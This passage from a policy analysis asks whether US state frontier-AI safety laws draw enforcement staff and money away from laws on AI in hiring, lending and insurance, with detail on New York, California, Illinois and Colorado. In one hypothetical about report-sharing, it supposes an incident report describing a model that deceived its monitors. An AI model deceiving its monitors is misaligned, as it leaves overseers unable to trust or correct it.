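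Methods overlap too, but unevenly. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. They found that both fields use auditing and documentation methods. Ethics researchers test for bias and write standard descriptions of models and datasets, while safety researchers write risk assessments and structured safety arguments. Researchers in both fields also deliberately attack systems to find harmful behaviour. Yet 95.4% of the papers did not engage with the other field in any depth. Of those that did, only 59 combined the two fields' concerns. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust against attack, a topic in about a fifth of the papers that did not engage in depth. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model score the papers and checked 272 of the scores themselves. They often disagreed with the model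 at first, so the figure of 59 is rough, but such errors are too small to explain the overall imbalance.

Co-authorship shows a similar gap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) studied 6,442 conference papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. About 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two fields. But 51% of researchers with at least two papers had used both fields' vocabulary. Keyword matching is a lenient test of expertise, but a state looking for someone who can understand both bias audits and safety frameworks would have candidates to interview.

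Those who doubt that the two kinds of law help each other can argue that the hard parts of enforcing them have little in common. Testing whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon takes biologists and security specialists, while proving discrimination takes statisticians and employment lawyers. Neither group could do the other's job.

New York's frontier act doesn't require state staff to test models for weapons risk. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own safety framework. Consumer protection lawyers already know how to prove a false statement or a missed filing. Only a breach of the safety framework will regularly call for technical judgement about a model. Illinois's private auditors will also check whether developers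 follow their own frameworks, rather than measure what the models can do.

This reply creates a problem for its defenders, because a lawyer who can work on both laws still can't work on both at the same hour. In an understaffed office, interchangeable skills make it easier to move people off hiring cases. The laws help each other only through things that staff can use twice, such as a document, a testing method or an understanding of how a model works. The earlier sum for an office of 20 changes accordingly:

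staff lost to other work = staff needed − staff funded − staff time saved by sharing

If the frontier law needs 8 people and the legislature funds 4, other work loses 4 people. If sharing saves one person's time, that loss falls to 3. Other work breaks even only if sharing saves the time of 4 people, which is a lot for an office of that size. If the legislature funds all 8 posts, any saving leaves the office better off.

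A new office could also grow into a general AI regulator. State AI regulation has grown out of other areas of law before. *Technology Federalism* (Kohler 2025) counts at least nineteen states that have adopted broad privacy laws since 2018, most of which also regulate automated decisions or profiling. Utah went further in 2024 by creating an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which works on regulatory proposals and lets companies test AI products under temporarily relaxed rules. It is a precedent for concentrating AI expertise in one office, but less of one for investigating complaints.

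New York's office is responsible only for the frontier law, and its yearly reports may recommend changes only to that law. Before the office could oversee AI in hiring or lending, the legislature would have to give it those duties and staff who know those subjects. Legislators might just as easily give it more frontier work.

### Laws that might go unenforced anyway

Application-level laws can fail even when an office has enough investigators. The obstacles include New York City's narrow definition of a covered tool, applicants' ignorance that software scored them, and the court order delaying enforcement in Colorado. Repealing a state's frontier law would not remove these obstacles.

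A December 2025 executive order adds to the legal obstacles. According to CSIS, it set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose laws federal officials consider onerous. A court challenge could stop an application-level law even in a state that has never regulated frontier models.

Industry opposition can also weaken a law before anyone has to enforce it. The best-documented examples come from frontier laws. CSIS reports that legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from New York's bill after fierce opposition, and that California's legislature added a similar duty in July 2025 and then dropped it. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that trade groups including NetChoice fought the audit duty in Illinois. They argued that it was premature because there were no certified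 auditors or settled methods, but the state kept it. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. Employers, lenders and software vendors have similar reasons to resist laws on their own decisions, though these episodes don't prove that they have succeeded.

Lack of political will is a less certain explanation. Kohler notes that some prominent legislators consider algorithmic discrimination a clearer and more immediate problem than catastrophic risk. They may be eager to pass a law against it, but their eagerness does not commit the enforcing agency to pursue difficult cases.

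A simple model shows when a frontier law would make no difference. If an office acts only on complaints, then

cases brought = the smaller of usable complaints and cases the staff can handle

Suppose the office gets 12 usable complaints a year and has staff for 40 cases. If a frontier law takes up half the staff, the office can still handle 20 cases, so it brings the same 12. The frontier law reduces enforcement only if it leaves staff for fewer than 12 cases.

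But several bottlenecks can limit enforcement at once, and some that appear to have other causes are really shortages of staff. Suppose the same office uses its spare investigators to check job advertisements and test hiring software, and finds 10 more violations a year that nobody had complained about, bringing its total to 22 cases. If those investigators move to the frontier law, the office still handles all 12 complaints, but its total falls to 12. Someone who looked only at the complaint queue would see no shortage of staff. More lawyers could also finish rules sooner or defend them better in court.

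An agency that waited for complaints while its investigators had room for more work was not short of staff, and more lawyers could not have widened its legal definitions or lifted a court order. New York City's agency had been able to fine employers for two and a half years before any state's frontier duties began. A frontier law therefore can't account for weak enforcement in that period, though it could still make a weak record worse.

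### Where the views part

All these views, including the view that the laws compete, make different predictions on four points that officials' records can at least partly test.

| Point in dispute | The laws compete | Separate pools | Mutual help | A different bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared offices | The same busy people handle both laws | Different people handle them | The same people reuse documents and methods | Sharing matters little, because staff are not what is missing |
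| Shared money | Frontier work is underfunded, or uses money that would have paid for other cases | Developers or new funds cover the frontier work | Spending on one law buys expertise for both | More money would produce few extra cases |
| Past enforcement | An active record declines once frontier duties begin | The record does not change | The record improves | The record was weak before any frontier law |
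| Political attention | Concern about catastrophe pushes present harms aside | Leaders can handle a few frontier decisions as well | Concern about one kind of harm builds support for acting on both | Leaders were already unwilling, or industry had already weakened the law |

Whether the two kinds of law share offices affects how much the other considerations matter. If nobody works on both, the laws can still compete for money, recruits and leaders' time, but a developer's incident report will not take an investigator off a hiring case.

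## Do the same state offices enforce both?

Reports and complaints under the two kinds of law mostly go to different state offices. In California, New York and Illinois, frontier developers report to an emergency or financial agency, while job applicants who suspect hiring software of bias complain to other offices. Enforcement overlaps mainly in the attorney general's office, which has to bring the large lawsuits under all three frontier laws. Even there, a frontier case may be more likely to delay a chatbot case than a hiring case.

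### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026 as a general technology regulator. Bloomberg Government's *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount* (2026) described an agency that would enforce a range of AI rules. The National Law Review expected it to coordinate the state's laws on social media, algorithmic pricing, chatbots and AI-generated performers. Under that plan, one office would have had both frontier and application-level duties.

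DIGIT, the office that opened, has a narrower job. It is the office that the RAISE Act, New York's frontier law, requires inside the Department of Financial Services (DFS). It will run the act's registration and reporting, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). Registration opened on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). None of this work concerns hiring, lending or insurance.

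DIGIT has funding but few staff so far. The New York State Senate's *Adopted Budget Report* (2026) lists its funding as $10.4 million, about half of the $21.2 million Hochul requested. In late September, just over three months before the act takes effect, she announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company.

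The same budget provides $1.7 million for ten new cannabis enforcement posts, or $170,000 each. At that rate, DIGIT's funding would cover about 60 people if it spent the money on nothing else. The real number will be lower because DIGIT will also need computer systems and outside experts, and its specialists may cost more. But even 20 people would be plenty to read the roughly one document a week that ten large developers would send. DIGIT therefore has little financial reason to borrow examiners from the rest of DFS, though slow hiring might still force it to. In February testimony to legislators, Kaitlin Asrow, then the acting head of DFS, called DIGIT "a stand-alone office supported by DFS" (Asrow 2026, *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*), and in its first months that support could well include staff.

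A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to a Taiwanese news report (張, 2026, *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*). The state plans for the centre to draw on more than 80 researchers. If it does, DIGIT will need fewer engineers of its own, though officials will still have to decide what to do with the researchers' findings.

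DFS was already working on AI before DIGIT opened. In 2024, Asrow developed three pieces of guidance for the firms DFS regulates, covering AI in underwriting and pricing, virtual-currency firms' handling of customer service and complaints, and cybersecurity risks. DFS also expects those firms to adapt their risk management to AI. The same department therefore oversees developers through DIGIT and insurers' and lenders' use of AI through its ordinary supervision.

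The frontier office has its own staff, but under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amended text of the RAISE Act, it reports to the superintendent of financial services, who also oversees banks, insurers and much else. Asrow spent most of her testimony on the cost of car, home and health insurance, and one paragraph on DIGIT. She also had to finish new rules for "buy now, pay later" loans. The legislature then added more insurance work, including a ban on setting car insurance rates by a driver's occupation, education, home ownership or individual zip code. That ban applies whether or not software sets the price, but enforcing it will require some of the same skills DFS would need to enforce a law on algorithmic discrimination.

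DFS's recent growth suggests that it can take on a specialist field without shrinking the others. Asrow led its virtual-currency supervision for four years and tripled the team. The department's insurance fraud bureau grew by 28% in the six months before her testimony. Over about three years it hired or promoted more than 1,000 people, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Financial Services Regulator Launches New Platform, Boosts Staffing* (2025), and took on its first class of trainee examiners since 2018. That total includes promotions, which don't add staff, and headcounts alone can't show whether examiners inspected insurers less thoroughly while the virtual-currency team grew. Still, the record fits the separate-pools argument better than the example of an office of 20 that gets a new law and no new staff.

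In the attorney general's office, by contrast, one team will work on several AI laws at once. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, as StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports. It will also help enforce laws on how chatbots respond to suicidal users, on chatbot features that could harm children, and on harmful intimate images, including AI-generated ones. Its work also covers laws on data security, deceptive business practices and advertisements that use AI in place of human performers, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

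These chatbot laws could count as application-level laws, since they govern a particular use of AI. But they protect people from products they use, not from decisions an employer or lender makes about them. Neither account of the unit mentions a law on hiring or lending. New York City enforces its own hiring law, and DFS supervises insurers and lenders. If a developer's incident occupies ASSET's lawyers for a month, the first cases delayed will probably involve chatbots or online scams.

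Frontier cases could still draw technical help away from discrimination cases, because ASSET also lends its expertise to the rest of the office. A civil rights lawyer investigating a landlord's screening software might ask ASSET for someone who can read the vendor's documentation and find that everyone qualified is busy with a frontier case. Before ASSET, though, that lawyer had no dedicated AI unit to ask. How much ASSET can help with discrimination cases depends on how many technologists it hires. James has named Cristy Phillips, a lawyer from the office's Economic Justice Division, to lead ASSET and is still recruiting the team.

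The work of enforcing frontier safety laws may also grow. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second act that would require independent audits, give regulators more power to scrutinise how companies develop models, and possibly let them limit the computing power companies use. Reviewing audits and supervising development would take far more staff than reading a document a week.

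### California

California divides the work more clearly. Its Office of Emergency Services receives developers' reports under SB 53 and enforces no law on hiring, lending or insurance. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) describes the governor's early 2026 proposal, which included two posts for this work in an agency of 1,914. The two people would set up one channel for incident reports and a confidential one for developers' risk summaries. Two more people would write a guide to sharing information about AI cybersecurity threats.

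If the emergency office reassigns the two people working on SB 53, it will be to something like a wildfire. Its managers also have to replace the state's emergency call system, a project that has been delayed to 2030 and that the legislature's analysts want paused. Developers' reports compete with that work for the managers' attention, but this doesn't reduce the enforcement available to a rejected job applicant.

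The applicant would normally complain to the Civil Rights Department. That department, the Privacy Protection Agency and the Department of Managed Health Care have no duties under SB 53, the frontier law, so enforcing it can't take up their investigators' time.

The attorney general's Department of Justice is the office that enforces both kinds of law. The governor proposed eight posts for SB 53 in this department of 6,093. The agenda does not show how many of the eight are for lawyers and how many are for technical staff. The attorney general also enforces the privacy rules, and the department's Public Rights Division has separate sections for civil rights, consumer protection and workers' rights.

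In the same budget, the department also asked for two lawyers and a legal secretary to pursue illegal online gambling, and expected them to run one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years. At that rate, eight people could run three to five cases at once. That seems enough for ordinary violations, since there are only a handful of large developers to sue. But a case against one of the richest companies in the world might need more lawyers than a gambling case, and the department would have to find them outside the team of eight.

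Suing the federal administration has placed a much larger new demand on California's civil rights lawyers than SB 53 has. By early 2026, the state's Department of Justice had filed more than 50 such lawsuits. It expected to spend $34 million on this work in the 2025–26 fiscal year, about fifteen times the $2.2 million a year the governor proposed for its SB 53 posts. Part of the work falls to the department's Public Rights Division, where it centres on immigration, discrimination and health care. If California brings fewer cases over discriminatory software in the next few years, researchers would need to rule out the federal lawsuits as the cause before attributing the drop to SB 53.

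### Illinois and Colorado

Illinois also sends the two kinds of work to separate agencies. The Department of Human Rights handles employment discrimination, including by AI, while the Emergency Management Agency runs the reporting system for frontier developers. But the Illinois attorney general will be involved in frontier matters earlier than New York's. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) explains that developers must send incident reports to both the Emergency Management Agency and the attorney general. In New York, the attorney general sees a report only if DIGIT passes it on.

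Direct reporting saves a step when the attorney general needs to act, but it means two offices have to read everything. The volume may rise, as Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. Developers must publish a report with each new model, so the work of reading those reports should grow roughly in line with the number of models. Work that depends on the number of large developers, such as reviewing annual audits, should grow more slowly, because one company can release many models.

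In Colorado, only the attorney general enforces the act on automated decisions. Armstrong and Vivek expect the office to rank complaints under the act among all its others about deceptive trade practices, and to investigate them as "available resources" allow. An applicant who was never told why she was rejected would therefore be in the same queue as someone cheated by a car dealer or a roofing company.

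They expect the extra work to be minimal, partly because they assume that most businesses will obey the law. They may be right, but if many businesses don't comply, the office will have to leave complaints about them unaddressed or drop others, even without a frontier law. If Colorado did pass a frontier law and the legislature staffed it as lightly as the act on automated decisions, the attorney general's existing lawyers would have to handle both, and the two kinds of law would compete directly for their time.

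The table compares the staffing of these offices. California's figures are the governor's proposals.

| Office | AI work | Staff | What else the office does |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York DIGIT | RAISE Act | First full-time employee announced in September 2026; $10.4 million budget | Nothing on hiring, lending or insurance |
| New York attorney general, ASSET unit | RAISE Act; laws on chatbots, intimate images and online safety | Head named; still hiring | Technical help for other bureaus |
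| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 reports | 2 posts | Disasters, emergency calls, state cybersecurity |
| California Department of Justice | SB 53 lawsuits | 8 posts | Privacy, civil rights, consumer protection, federal lawsuits |
| Colorado attorney general | Act on automated decisions | 0.4 of a lawyer, for one year of rulemaking | All other consumer complaints |

California's proposal would assign ten people to enforce a frontier law that covers a few companies, while Colorado has hired the equivalent of less than half a full-time lawyer for an application-level law that may cover thousands. The comparison is partly unfair because California's attorney general already had lawyers working on privacy and discrimination, whom the count of new posts leaves out. But it suggests that a frontier law can come with its own staff, and that an application-level law can be understaffed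 even where no frontier law competes with it.

### What else is on the attorneys general's desks

Attorneys general also deal with harms from chatbots and AI-generated images, which involve neither catastrophic risk nor a decision by an employer or a lender. Urbanmag reports that a large group of them, including New York's and Colorado's, wrote a letter about nonconsensual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. In the year before the letter, James had also joined bipartisan efforts to persuade technology firms to add safeguards to their chatbots. The Utah Attorney General describes a task force of attorneys general that plans to develop basic safeguards for AI developers, with particular attention to children. Colorado's lawyers also have to defend the state's AI law against xAI's lawsuit. A letter or a task force takes much less work than a lawsuit, and states can share that work, but each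 still needs someone who understands the technology.

Without timesheets, it is hard to tell whether chatbot harms take more staff time than either kind of law. In New York they probably do for now, since the RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027 and most of the specific AI laws on ASSET's list concern chatbots or AI-generated images. The same is likely in Colorado, which has no frontier law and where a court order still prevents the attorney general from enforcing the act on automated decisions. The answer is less clear in California, where the governor proposed eight posts at the Department of Justice for SB 53, four for a law on labelling AI-generated content and two for one on social media warnings. None of those posts is for chatbot cases, which existing consumer protection staff would have to take on.

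AI of any kind is also a small part of these offices' work. In the week James announced ASSET, *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026) also reported a lawsuit over forced labour at a former hotel in Rochester, the arrest of a property broker accused of deed theft, and a court order that bars a Syracuse landlord from owning rental housing after he left lead hazards in his properties. Each of these cases probably needed a decision from someone senior. One frontier case would add to a long list, and an attorney general who had to postpone something could choose any case on that list.

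Shortages of AI staff are common across state governments. StateScoop cites a survey by the national association of state chief information officers in which 75% of respondents called insufficient staffing a major challenge and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. These officers manage the government's own technology and don't enforce laws against companies, so the figures don't measure enforcement capacity. But the officers are looking for some of the same people as ASSET and DIGIT.

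### Which skills the work needs

Under the RAISE Act, a large developer's safety framework must explain how managers make sure staff follow it. Checking this is ordinary compliance work, in which a reviewer compares what the company promised with what it did. Even on biological weapons, the state often doesn't need a biologist, because it can check only whether the company ran the tests it promised. But it does need a security engineer to check how the company protects unreleased model weights.

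Colorado's investigators will instead ask whether the employer sent a notice, whether its explanation was accurate, and whether the person who reviewed the decision had the authority to change it. A consumer protection lawyer can answer most of these questions from emails and records, and would need a statistician and an employment lawyer only to investigate suspected discrimination.

Both investigations involve reading what developers write about their products. Colorado requires companies that sell decision software to tell customers about its intended uses, the kinds of data they trained it on, its known limits and how a person should review its output. A technologist who can tell whether a frontier developer's report leaves something out could do the same with a vendor's manual. ASSET could usefully lend such technologists to other bureaus, but both teams would ask for them at the same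 time.

Compliance skills are also useful to both teams. A DFS examiner checking whether an insurer follows its own AI risk controls asks much the same question as a DIGIT official checking whether a developer follows its safety framework. Gilman's compliance background would suit either job. But a biologist or an employment lawyer would rarely be useful to both teams, so the teams have little reason to compete for them.

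Cybersecurity is the nearest thing to a common subject. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a senior New York regulator told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful new AI model may be a reason to update their assessments of cyber risk. DFS has enforced its own cybersecurity rules on those firms for years. If DIGIT's staff learn that a new model is unusually good at breaking into computer systems, that information would help bank examiners protect banks' systems, but it would not help them judge whether a bank's lending software treats applicants fairly.

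The offices can still compete for recruits even though their budgets are separate. DIGIT and ASSET are hiring at the same time, and Asrow told legislators that DFS had made recruiting subject-matter experts a priority. A security engineer who accepts DIGIT's offer isn't available to help ASSET with a chatbot case. Higher pay would help one office fill its posts, but at first some of its hires would be people who would otherwise have worked for the other offices.

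### How New York can pass reports on

New York's amended act allows DIGIT to send incident reports and summaries of developers' risk assessments to "other governmental entities". In deciding whether to send them, DIGIT may consider how serious an incident was, whether a risk continues, and whether agencies need to coordinate. It may also consider trade secrets, a developer's security and national security. The act singles out the attorney general, to whom DIGIT must at least consider sending the material.

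The attorney general will often need these reports to bring a case. Suppose a developer tells the public that it has had no serious incidents, but a report in DIGIT's files describes a model that deceived its monitors. At first, only DIGIT can see the contradiction. ASSET's lawyers can sue over the false statement if DIGIT forwards the report, but otherwise they may never learn that the statement was false unless an employee comes forward.

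The RAISE Act adds to a developer's duties under other laws without replacing any of them. Where the facts support it, ASSET could therefore bring claims under both the RAISE Act and the state's law on deceptive business practices in the same case. Lawyers who had already studied a developer's statements about safety in a chatbot case would need less time to prepare a RAISE Act claim, but only in cases against the same few companies.

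Someone who enforces a law on hiring or lending would get much less from the reports. Neither an incident report nor a summary of catastrophic risk would show that a lender's software rejects too many older applicants. DIGIT must also restrict the reports on internal use to people with authority to see them, so an investigator in another bureau couldn't search them without that authority. A report remains exempt from the state's public records law after DIGIT forwards it.

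DIGIT could also share reports outside New York, since the act doesn't limit sharing to New York agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel between states. This could save the three frontier states some duplicated work, because one state's specialists could analyse an incident and send the others their conclusions. It would also give Colorado's attorney general some warning of dangerous models even though his state has no frontier law, but he has no new staff to read the reports.

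## Are the laws paid for from the same budget?

The laws are mostly paid for from different budgets. New York and Illinois charge large frontier developers for the cost of running their frontier laws, so that work should take little money from other laws. However, the developers' payments may not cover the attorney general's work in those states. California pays for SB 53 from its general fund, the tax money that supports most of what the state does. But the sum is tiny, and California has borrowed far more from a fund meant for consumer protection cases.

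### Four ways to pay

Funding a new law can most easily reduce the money for an old one when both depend on the general fund. Legislators divide that fund every year, and money they spend on reading incident reports is not available for investigating landlords. Laws can also compete for money within a department after legislators have set its budget. The Colorado General Assembly funded its act on automated decisions through the part of the attorney general's budget that covers consumer protection, antitrust and civil rights, which makes it easier to move money and staff between these kinds of cases.

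With an assessment, the regulator works out what it costs to oversee an industry and bills the firms in it. The money exists only because a law requires the oversight, so repealing that law would free no money for other cases. California partly funds its utility regulator this way. The California Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) lists eight permanent posts to review long-term plans for burying power lines, at $1.9 million a year from an account that utilities pay into. SB 53 needs about the same number of people at the state's Department of Justice, but taxpayers pay for them.

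A regulator can only bill firms it can identify. New York will have a list of large developers, while Colorado has no register of deployers, and many deployers would be too small to be worth billing. This helps explain why fees can fund a frontier law more easily than a law on hiring tools. Insurance and banking are exceptions among application-level fields because their regulators already know every firm and charge them fees.

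Penalties can also pay for enforcement, if the state puts them into a fund for later cases. One large settlement may cover years of work, but an office can't plan a permanent team around money it might not win. The office also has a reason to prefer profitable cases to important ones. When several laws draw on one penalty fund, they compete for it just as they would for tax money.

Finally, a law can require firms to pay for their own audits, as Illinois does for frontier developers and New York City does for employers that use hiring software. That money never passes through a public budget, so the laws don't compete for it. They can still compete for staff, because a specialist who joins an audit firm is no longer available to a state office.

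### What New York can charge developers

Section 1428 of New York's RAISE Act requires the Department of Financial Services to charge large frontier developers for the operating expenses of administering the act, "including all direct and indirect costs". Direct costs would include salaries at DIGIT, the office that administers the act. Indirect costs would normally include a share of what DIGIT uses but doesn't pay for directly, such as office space, payroll staff and computer support. If the department lends DIGIT a recruiter for a month, it should be able to bill developers for the recruiter's time.

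The New York State Senate's text of the act doesn't set the amount developers must pay. It requires "pro rata" shares but doesn't specify whether they are based on revenue, the number of models or an equal split among developers. If DIGIT spent its whole $10.4 million budget in a year and ten developers split the cost equally, each would pay $1.04 million. That is about 0.2% of revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest companies. The state has a strong means of collecting, because a developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without paying.

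Legislators can still limit the budget of an office funded by an assessment on developers. DIGIT had to start hiring before the act took effect, and legislators had to approve its budget first. They approved about half of what Governor Hochul had requested, although developers are supposed to cover the costs eventually.

It is less clear whether developers must also pay for the attorney general's lawsuits, but they probably don't have to. The Department of Financial Services sets the assessment, "operating expenses" describes an office better than a lawsuit, and the separate section on the attorney general's suits does not mention the assessment. On the other hand, the act refers to the cost of administering its obligations without limiting this to one agency's costs, and suing a developer that breaks an obligation could count as administering it. If the narrower reading is right, developers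 would pay for DIGIT, while the attorney general would have to find the money for lawsuits elsewhere.

California's budget gives a rough idea of what those lawsuits might cost. The attorney general's proposed team for illegal online gambling would cost $1.1 million a year. If the team handled one or two cases at a time and each took three years, a case would cost between $1.7 million and $3.3 million. In New York, the penalty for a developer's first violation is at most $1 million, and the section on penalties does not reserve the money for the attorney general's office. A case over a single violation could therefore cost more than it brings in, and a long one would use money that could otherwise pay for cases about chatbots, landlords or loans.

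### SB 53's two estimates

In 2025, California's legislature changed which office would receive developers' reports under SB 53, and the cost estimates changed as well. An earlier version of the bill gave the job to the attorney general's Department of Justice. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. It planned to add eight lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries to its Consumer Protection Section, and told legislators that it could not carry out the bill without new money.

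This is close to the example of an office of 20 that is given a frontier law to enforce, except that here the office refused to do the work with its existing staff. If the legislature had passed that version without funding it, either lawyers in the Consumer Protection Section would have had to review incident reports instead of working on other cases, or the reports would have gone unread.

The final version moved the reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis prepared for the last votes on the bill, estimated that office's costs at perhaps the low millions of dollars a year, plus a possibly significant sum to set up the reporting system. It gave no firm figure for the Department of Justice, whose costs would depend on how many cases the attorney general brought and would be at least the low hundreds of thousands of dollars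 if he hired anyone.

The governor's budget for 2026–27 still asked for eight posts and $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, the same number of posts the department had wanted before responsibility for the reporting system moved to the Office of Emergency Services. It asked for two posts and $618,000 for the emergency office. The administration told the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee that late amendments had kept the emergency office's costs out of the earlier analysis, although the September analysis did give a rough range for them.

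The Department of Justice may need all eight people for lawsuits against some of the world's richest companies, in which case the first estimate was too low. Or it may have more staff than SB 53 requires. If five people could do the work, the other three might help with ordinary consumer cases, and the frontier law would have added to the attorney general's capacity for other work. The emergency office, by contrast, risks being underfunded. If its real costs turned out to be $2 million a year, its $618,000 would leave about 70% of the work unfunded. Its two people may well be enough to handle reports from a handful of developers, but they would have little room for a sudden increase.

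SB 53 creates some costs outside these two offices. According to the September analysis, the Department of Technology, which advises the legislature on updating the law's definitions, would spend perhaps hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The law also provides for a plan for a public computing cluster, which the responsible agency expected to cost $2.5 million. California has to carry out that part only if the legislature funds it. That money would count as spending under a frontier law but wouldn't pay for any enforcement.

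### What California granted

Both requests appear to have gone through unchanged. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's list for a 28 May 2026 vote recommends approving them as the governor proposed, and so does the California Assembly Budget Committee's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*. Both chambers agreed a month before the final budget, so the posts very probably stayed in it.

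Together, SB 53's posts cost about $2.8 million a year. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026) puts general fund spending at $251.5 billion, so SB 53 accounts for roughly one dollar in every 90,000. Legislators had to raise more than $5 billion in new revenue and cut programmes to balance the budget, and every new post competed with other spending. But cancelling SB 53's posts would not have noticeably changed anyone else's budget.

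Competition is more likely to appear within the Department of Justice's own budget. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), the governor's proposal gave the department 11 fewer posts than the year before and $19 million less from the general fund. The eight SB 53 posts were therefore added to a workforce that was shrinking slightly overall, so a count of new posts can overstate how much an office has grown. This doesn't show that SB 53 displaced anyone. The Legislative Analyst's Office attributes the drop in money to a mixture of technical and workload adjustments, and a department with more than 6,000 posts gains and loses a few every year.

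None of the 24 Department of Justice items in the Assembly's plan is labelled as funding for the state's new rules on automated decisions, which the attorney general can also enforce. One likely reason is that the budget regularly includes the costs of newly passed bills, such as SB 53, but these rules came from the Privacy Protection Agency under an older law, so no new bill required anyone to estimate the attorney general's costs. The attorney general's existing privacy lawyers will presumably enforce the rules.

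### A penalty fund that ran low

California's clearest case of consumer protection losing money has little to do with frontier AI. Penalties from false advertising and unfair competition cases go into the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which the attorney general can spend on investigating and prosecuting consumer protection cases. The state lent $130 million from the fund to the general fund in 2024–25 and another $150 million in 2025–26. As a result, the Unfair Competition Law Fund's balance was due to fall from $216 million to $39 million and then to $1.9 million in 2026–27. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027–28, but no law sets a date.

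Those loans would pay for SB 53's eight Department of Justice positions for more than a century. They also affect application-level enforcement more directly than SB 53 does, because an attorney general suing a company over deceptive claims about its hiring software might well draw on this fund. With $1.9 million left, the attorney general could start one or two cases like the gambling cases, but not a large investigation with several outside experts.

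New laws are adding to the demand on the penalty fund. The governor asked to use it to pay for the new staff positions under laws on AI-generated content ($1.2 million), social media warnings ($595,000) and illegal gambling ($1.1 million). These laws compete with one another for the money in the fund, but not with SB 53, which the general fund pays for. SB 53 does worsen the general fund shortage that led the state to borrow from the penalty fund, but a year of its costs equals about 1% of the two loans.

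### Where costly bills meet

Bills can also compete for money before they become law. In California, the appropriations committee in each chamber places bills that would cost more than a certain amount in the suspense file, then decides on all of them at a single hearing, usually with little public explanation. If a bill on frontier models and a bill on hiring software are both in the file, a committee that wants to limit spending can approve one and hold back the other.

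A high cost estimate therefore makes a bill less likely to pass, which puts application-level bills at a disadvantage when they cover the government's own software. When Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024, its courts and probation service estimated that they would need $673,957 and 7.6 full-time staff in the first year, according to the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *Final Fiscal Note* (2024). Those staff would have documented and assessed the department's own computer systems and handled appeals against decisions made with them, rather than enforcing the law against private companies. The legislature's analysts read the law more narrowly and left the cost out of their estimate. Frontier laws rarely raise this problem, because states don't train frontier models.

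AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing and lending, passed the appropriations committees of both chambers in 2025. SB 53 therefore did not displace it in the suspense file, where those committees decide which costly bills advance. AB 1018's author then postponed it to 2026 instead of seeking a final Senate vote.

The two kinds of law can also share a budget request. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a bill that would have required the Department of Justice to build its own AI expertise and choose a team responsible for AI issues. The committee considered the bill on the same day as SB 53. That team could have helped with both a developer's incident report and a landlord's screening software. But the two bills could also have competed, since both asked for specialists in the same department and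 the committee could have decided that one group was enough.

### Three Colorado laws and $46,190

Colorado's legislature has passed three laws on automated decisions since 2024 and has paid for very little enforcement. For the 2024 law, its analysts assumed that the attorney general could review complaints and receive developers' reports of discrimination with his existing budget, and the legislature appropriated nothing. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law by five months, and the Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004* (2025) again found no need for an appropriation.

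Legislators introduced the 2026 act to replace that law on 1 May, and the governor signed it on 14 May (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Armstrong and Vivek's first fiscal note, dated 4 May, allowed for 0.8 of a lawyer's working year and $100,403. A day later, the Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff's *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis* (2026) cut this to 0.4 of a year and $46,190, citing new information from the attorney general's department without describing it. The department may have found that it needed less time for the rules, or planned to use lawyers it already had.

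Colorado Joint Budget Committee Staff confirmed the lower figure on 7 May, and the signed act contains the same $46,190 and 0.4 of a full-time post. Armstrong and Vivek's revised note adds about $10,000 for overheads such as employee insurance, which the state budgets separately. The fiscal year began in July and the rules are due by 1 January 2027, so the money is enough for one lawyer to work on them four days a week for six months.

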